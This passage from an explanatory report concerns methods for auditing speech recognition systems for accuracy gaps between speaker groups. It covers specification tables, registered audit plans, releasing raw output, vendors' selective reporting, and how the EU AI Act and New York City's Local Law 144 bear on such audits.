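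They offer three reasons why this is bearable. The first is that people make the references once and everyone can reuse them. Reuse does limit the cost, but systems also learn to imitate shared references, as the leading models did with VoxPopuli, so a public set loses value over time. The second is that the work would sustain skilled transcribers, which benefits them but doesn't reduce the cost. The third, and most convincing, is that auditors can limit the extra work to speakers for whom the convention makes a difference.

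Choi and colleagues also argue that companies that market their software as accessible to everyone should pay for evaluating it by the conventions of the people they claim to serve. Companies have the money, but auditors would then depend financially on the companies they audit. A common fund, or reference transcripts commissioned by an archive, would avoid this dependence.

### Specification tables

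A specification table gives the gap under every defensible combination of choices, including transcription convention, cleaning, averaging and matching. Researchers also call this approach a multiverse analysis, because each combination is a version of the study that someone could reasonably have run.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. An auditor compares two groups and has three decisions to make: verbatim or non-verbatim references, all recordings or only the digital ones, and pooled or averaged WER. The cells give the gap in percentage points:

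| References | Recordings | Pooled WER | Averaged WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Digital only | 4 | 6 |
| Verbatim | All | 6 | 9 |
| Non-verbatim | Digital only | 6 | 10 |
| Non-verbatim | All | 9 | 14 |

The gap is positive in all eight cells and ranges from 4 to 14 points, so these three choices change its size but not its direction.

Auditors usually check robustness by changing one decision at a time and putting it back before changing the next, which misses how the decisions interact. In the table, each of the three changes adds 2 points to the gap in the top left cell when made alone, so one would expect a gap of 10 points after making all three. The actual gap is 14 points because the changes reinforce each other.

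Koenecke and colleagues ran checks that changed one decision at a time. For instance, they removed snippets containing place names that the systems could not spell, such as "Tarboro" and "Yurok" (the systems often wrote "humble" for Humboldt), and reported that the results did not meaningfully change. Such checks are useful, but they can't rule out a larger change when several decisions differ at once.

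Mei and colleagues come closer to a full table. Their five levels of cleaning, two ways of averaging and two samples make 20 combinations, and their tables of WERs cover eight. Four of the eight form a complete grid, all with the heaviest cleaning. These are the gaps between speakers with aphasia and control speakers, averaged over the six services:

| | All snippets | Matched snippets |
|---|---|---|
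| Pooled WER | 7.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Averaged WER | 11.0 points | 3.5 points |

The largest average gap is four times the smallest. The 24 gaps behind these averages range from 1 to 13 points across the services. Averaging adds 3.5 points to the gap in the full sample but less than 1 in the matched sample, probably because matching on word count gave both groups snippets of similar length.

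Most of a specification table takes little work to produce, because changing the cleaning rules, the average or the matching method only requires a program to rescore the saved output. New references require transcribers, and segmenting the audio differently requires rerunning every system, so these two choices will usually have the fewest variants.

The cells of a table are not independent evidence, because they come from the same speakers. If the speakers in the invented example happen to be unusual, all eight cells will be wrong together. To show this sampling error as well, the auditor can resample the speakers many times and recalculate the whole table each time.

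### Which combinations belong in the table

A table of every possible combination would be useless, since someone can always think of a bad method that produces an extreme result. The three tests that Choi and colleagues apply to conventions (professional use, a clear purpose and no intent to favour a system) also work well for other choices.

Some choices are acceptable separately but can give misleading results together. For example, scoring verbatim output against non-verbatim references without cleaning counts correctly transcribed words as errors. An audit should leave this combination out if its purpose is to measure recognition, but keep it if the purpose is to find out how much editing a user who wants clean text would have to do.

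Specifying the audit's question rules out more cells than any test of method does. In the invented table, suppose that the auditor wants to know how well the software serves two groups of witnesses in court, where the wording matters, and that only one group's archive used tape. The auditor can then exclude the non-verbatim rows, which use a different kind of transcript, and the rows with all recordings, which include a known confounder. That leaves a gap of 4 points pooled or 6 averaged, so most of the original range of 4 to 14 points came from mixing results that address different questions.

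In the real grid too, matching on word count removes part of what aphasia does to speech, so the matched column isn't an alternative estimate of the service that people with aphasia receive. It belongs in a separate table, under its own question.

These exclusions give an auditor another way to influence the result. The remedy is to decide on them before seeing the gaps and to list the excluded cells in an appendix, with the reason for each.

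A mean that gives every cell in the table equal weight gives more weight to whatever the auditor divided most finely. The mean of the eight invented gaps is 8 points. If the auditor adds a second verbatim convention, which differs from the first only in its punctuation and gives the same gaps, the table has 12 cells and the mean falls to 7.4, although nobody has learned anything new about the software.

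Choi and colleagues reject an average over conventions for a similar reason. Equal weights would treat verbatim and non-verbatim references as equally important to a clinic and to a captioning service, which they are not. An average also hides the spread, since WERs of 10% and 14% under two conventions have the same mean as WERs of 5% and 19%. It is better to report the result for the combination of choices that best fits the audit's purpose, chosen in advance, along with the lowest and highest gaps among the other defensible combinations.

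### What to fix and what to leave open

If auditors each choose their own methods, nobody can compare two audits or tell whether a gap has narrowed since the last one. A common protocol solves that problem. It also makes manipulation harder, because a company can't pick its own cleaning rules.

A poor choice could become permanent. According to Choi and colleagues, three of the most widely used test sets (LibriSpeech, Common Voice and FLEURS) have references without disfluencies, and this is so common that people who publish results on them seldom mention it. A protocol written mainly for fluent speakers of standard English could give developers a reason to neglect many other groups at once.

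Mei and colleagues, by contrast, want each community's preferences to set the standard. This would make a common method harder to maintain, especially because they expect those preferences to change over time. If auditors followed only community preferences, audits of aphasic and stuttered speech might have no method in common.

An audit can serve both aims by reporting at least two results. One follows a fixed, numbered version of a protocol, so that it can be compared with other audits and other years. The other follows the needs of the people being studied. If the protocol proves flawed, its maintainers can publish a new version, and auditors can score their saved output under both versions to keep results comparable over time. The disclosure list should never vary.

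### Registering the plan

An auditor can file a dated plan in a public registry before running the systems. The plan would state the audit's question, the main combination of choices, the alternatives for the specification table, and the rules for excluding snippets and speakers. Neither audit mentions such a plan.

A registered plan shows that the auditor didn't choose the headline result after seeing it, but the plan may still be a bad one. A specification table shows how much the result depends on the plan, though readers can't tell from the table whether the auditor left out inconvenient cells.

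Researchers may also have to change a plan when software fails. When Google's default model failed, Mei and colleagues tried three others and used Chirp, which they describe as Google's best general model at the time. The switch was sensible, since few customers would accept a WER of 57%, but they made it after seeing results, and it gave Google several attempts while most of the other services kept their defaults. Under a registered plan, they could still have switched, but would have reported both results and marked the change. A better plan would include a rule for this problem, such as replacing any model that returns no text for more than a set share of files.

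Registration is weaker when the recordings are old and public, because the auditor may already know how systems perform on them. To get around this, the auditor can test the procedure on a few speakers, register the plan, and then report results only for the remaining speakers.

### Releasing the raw output

Others can check or extend a specification table only if they have the systems' raw output and the reference transcripts. Saved output matters more for commercial speech recognition than for most software, because companies replace their models and nobody outside can run the old ones.

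Koenecke and colleagues published their code and, for the Black speakers from CORAAL, the audio snippets, the human transcripts and the output of all five systems. For privacy reasons, they could publish only the error rates for the white speakers from Voices of California. Outsiders can therefore apply a new cleaning rule to one group but not the other. If a rule lowers the WER for Black speakers by 3 points, outsiders can't tell whether the gap has shrunk by 3 points or stayed the same.

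When an archive can't release transcripts, the auditor can still publish the number of substitutions, deletions, insertions and reference words in each snippet, with an anonymous speaker ID. Readers can then switch between pooled and averaged WER, calculate uncertainty by speaker and compare the types of error. To test new cleaning rules or references, outsiders could send their code to the archive, which would run it and return only the counts.

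### Selective reporting by companies

Companies that sell speech recognition increasingly publish their own comparisons, and Mei and colleagues note that these companies tend to rate their own products above their competitors'. The researchers warn of cherry-picked results and of "audit-washing", in which a weak audit gives the appearance of accountability.

Their own data show how little a company would have to do. In the four-cell grid above, the service with the smallest gap changes from cell to cell:

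| | All snippets | Matched snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled WER | Google and Rev AI (6 points) | Google (1 point) |
| Averaged WER | Rev AI (9 points) | Microsoft and Rev AI (2 points) |

Three of the six companies could truthfully claim the smallest gap, or a tie for it, by choosing which cell of the table to report. Nothing suggests that any of them has done so with these data. The gaps are calculated from rounded WERs, so some of the differences between them may not be real. Buyers can best protect themselves by asking for the whole table, or by naming the cell that fits their intended use before the company reports any results.

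### What leaderboards, standards and laws require

No leaderboard, standard or law considered here requires all eight items on the disclosure list, and none requires a specification table.

Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard goes furthest in standardizing a method. It ranks models by WER across several datasets, after cleaning all the texts with one public program. Choi and colleagues point out that WER is its only measure of quality, and they call for each WER to be labeled with the transcription convention it is based on. A ranking by overall WER also doesn't show gaps between speaker groups, and the order of models can change with the group, as Whisper's rank did with the type of aphasia.

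Written standards for transcripts, such as CHAT and the guidelines of the National Court Reporters Association in the United States, cover how to write speech down but not how to compare a machine's errors between groups. Choi and colleagues would like the transcription convention to be a required field in datasheets, the forms that many researchers use to document a dataset, but filling in a datasheet is voluntary.

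Neither the European Union's AI Act nor New York City's Local Law 144 requires the kind of audit described here, though Mei and colleagues cite both as laws that mandate audits of AI.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Speech recognition is not on the list of high-risk uses. A recogniser can fall under the rules as part of a system that is, such as one that evaluates job candidates, although the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. For high-risk systems, the relevant duties are these:

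- Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing training and test data. They cover the data's origin, its labelling and cleaning, and an examination for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a statement of the metrics used.
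- Annex IV requires technical documentation of the test procedures, the test data and the metrics, with dated and signed test reports.

This covers much of the disclosure list, but providers give the technical documentation to the authorities on request, not to the public. The Act doesn't specify WER, a transcription convention, an averaging method or a maximum gap. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside auditor.

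New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to substantially assist or replace hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The city's rules for the law define the calculation exactly. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the category selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each category that scores above the median. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The published summary must include these ratios, the number of applicants in each category, and the source and an explanation of the data.

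If a hiring tool transcribes interviews and scores the text, its auditor must compare groups' scores but need not compare their transcripts. Recognition errors might lower one group's scores, but the comparison would not separate those errors from other causes. An employer could also pass the audit with a score ratio near 1 even if one group's transcripts were much less accurate. The required categories do not include disability, so the calculation would not compare applicants with and without aphasia.
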